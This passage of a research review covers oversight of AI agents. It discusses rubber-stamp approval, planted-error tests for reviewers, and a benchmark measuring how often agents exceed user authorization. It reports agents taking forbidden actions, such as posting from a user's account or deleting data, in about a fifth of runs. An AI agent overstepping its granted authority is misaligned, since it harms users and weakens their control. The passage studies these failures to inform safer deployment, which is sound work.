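A person who approves every command may start to do so automatically. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify an agent by how people actually supervise it, and they propose looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If it is clear from the logs that reviewers accept almost everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

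They also propose planting wrong proposals, which software blocks before they do harm, and counting how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches all 149 of 149 planted errors probably misses no more than 2 per cent of errors like them. The planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, as short bursts of frequent targets did for people searching images. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work.

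### Agents that exceed their authority

Many companies rely on instructions to keep agents from taking actions the company has not delegated. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tests how well agents stay within what a user has asked for.

The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and built 286 short tasks from them in simulated software. For each task, they listed in advance the actions that would count as overstepping. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account. Nothing blocked the forbidden actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. It could also ask questions of a simulated user, who refused any request to overstep.

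The researchers tested four recent models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The rate was 10.5 per cent for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26.6 per cent for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and the combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep less often.

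Higher stakes made little difference to how often agents took a forbidden action. In 91 pairs of tasks, the action did direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents took it in 17.9 per cent of runs with the harmful version and 20.8 per cent with the harmless one, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the suspicion that agents do not take more care when more depends on the result, though the study did not test people on the same tasks for comparison.

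The tasks behind the 19.2 per cent figure came from known failures and put agents under pressure to overstep, so the figure does not measure how often they overstep in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026) found a rate of 19.51 per cent for coding agents, also in scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions on their lists, so they may have missed other oversteps.

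#### What this means for relying on instructions

Zhang and colleagues also made sure that nothing the agent could see stated the boundary. Their result therefore mainly shows how badly agents infer unstated limits, and is weaker evidence of how well they obey stated ones.

Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code on the same scenarios with and without a statement in the prompt of what it had permission to do. It never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 17.1 per cent of scenarios without it. Stating the limits clearly helps a great deal, but the reported statistics imply only about 76 pairs of scenarios. Seeing no overstepping in 76 trials leaves an upper bound of 3.9 per cent on the true rate, nearly 800 times the limit of 1 in 20,000 in the earlier example. Qu and colleagues also suspect that agents match the wording of the statement instead of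 working out where the task ends, so they may not respect a limit that the user forgets to mention.

Stated rules can also fail, as they did at PocketOS and in Summer Yue's inbox, so a company should both state the limits and withhold permissions the agent doesn't need. PocketOS's Railway access token covered its whole account. Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, but as Abdelwahab describes them, the tokens differ in how much of an account they reach, so a token for one project might still allow an agent to delete that project's volumes.

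Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents may have asked more often when the boundary was easier to see. Of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, 68 per cent had no question until after the first overstep.

Products that ask before continuing may not solve the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenHands, a harness of this kind, had much lower rates of unrequested action than more permissive products. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, its rate was 18.1 per cent, only slightly below the 19.6 and 19.7 per cent of the other two harnesses.

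Rehearsals are more promising. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. Agents finished without overstepping in 75.7 per cent of single runs, and did so in all three runs 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent if the runs had been independent. An agent that will overstep on a particular task therefore often does so on the first run, which could be a rehearsal in a harmless copy.

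### Tying autonomy to measured reliability

Some researchers want companies to give agents more freedom only as evidence of their reliability accumulates. In Princeton University's submission to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent moves from a sandbox to real work. These minimums should depend on the job, because an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be a useful assistant while a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. They also recommend retesting agents regularly.

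They don't specify the reliability scores required for particular jobs. The expected-loss rule could set one for a decisive action, because a limit of 1 failure in 20,000 attempts means a reliability of 99.995 per cent. A company would have to measure the agent's reliability on that action alone.

Hsu and colleagues make a more detailed proposal for banks and other financial firms in a working draft dated September 2026. They describe an Agent Reliability Profile, a document that lists how independently and in what setting an agent acts, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For example, a bank might certify an agent to investigate failed payments and draft corrections, while software prevents it from moving money.

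The evidence behind a Profile can come from the firm's own documents, its own tests, or tests by an independent assessor. Each of the Profile's four parts gets its own level of assurance, and the whole Profile gets the lowest of the four, so strong evidence about the controls can't make up for weak evidence about how people supervise the agent.

Profiles also contain floors, which are conditions an agent must meet regardless of its average. In an example for a coding agent, one floor is that the agent attempts no catastrophic action during the tests. This floor comes close to a hard limit on ruinous losses, but its value depends on the number of tests. After 100 clean runs, the agent's failure probability could still be as high as 3 per cent. Hsu and colleagues leave the number of tests to each test plan and list it as an open research question.

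In both worked examples, the Profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change materially. Strong claims therefore take a lot of machine time to maintain. If the firm has to repeat 60,000 ten-minute trials every month, it needs 14 machines running continuously. Repeating 2,900 trials would take one machine about 20 days.

No US bank has to produce such a document. In April 2026, federal regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried Profiles on real deployments, and they leave it to later research to determine which parts of a Profile best predict actual incidents.
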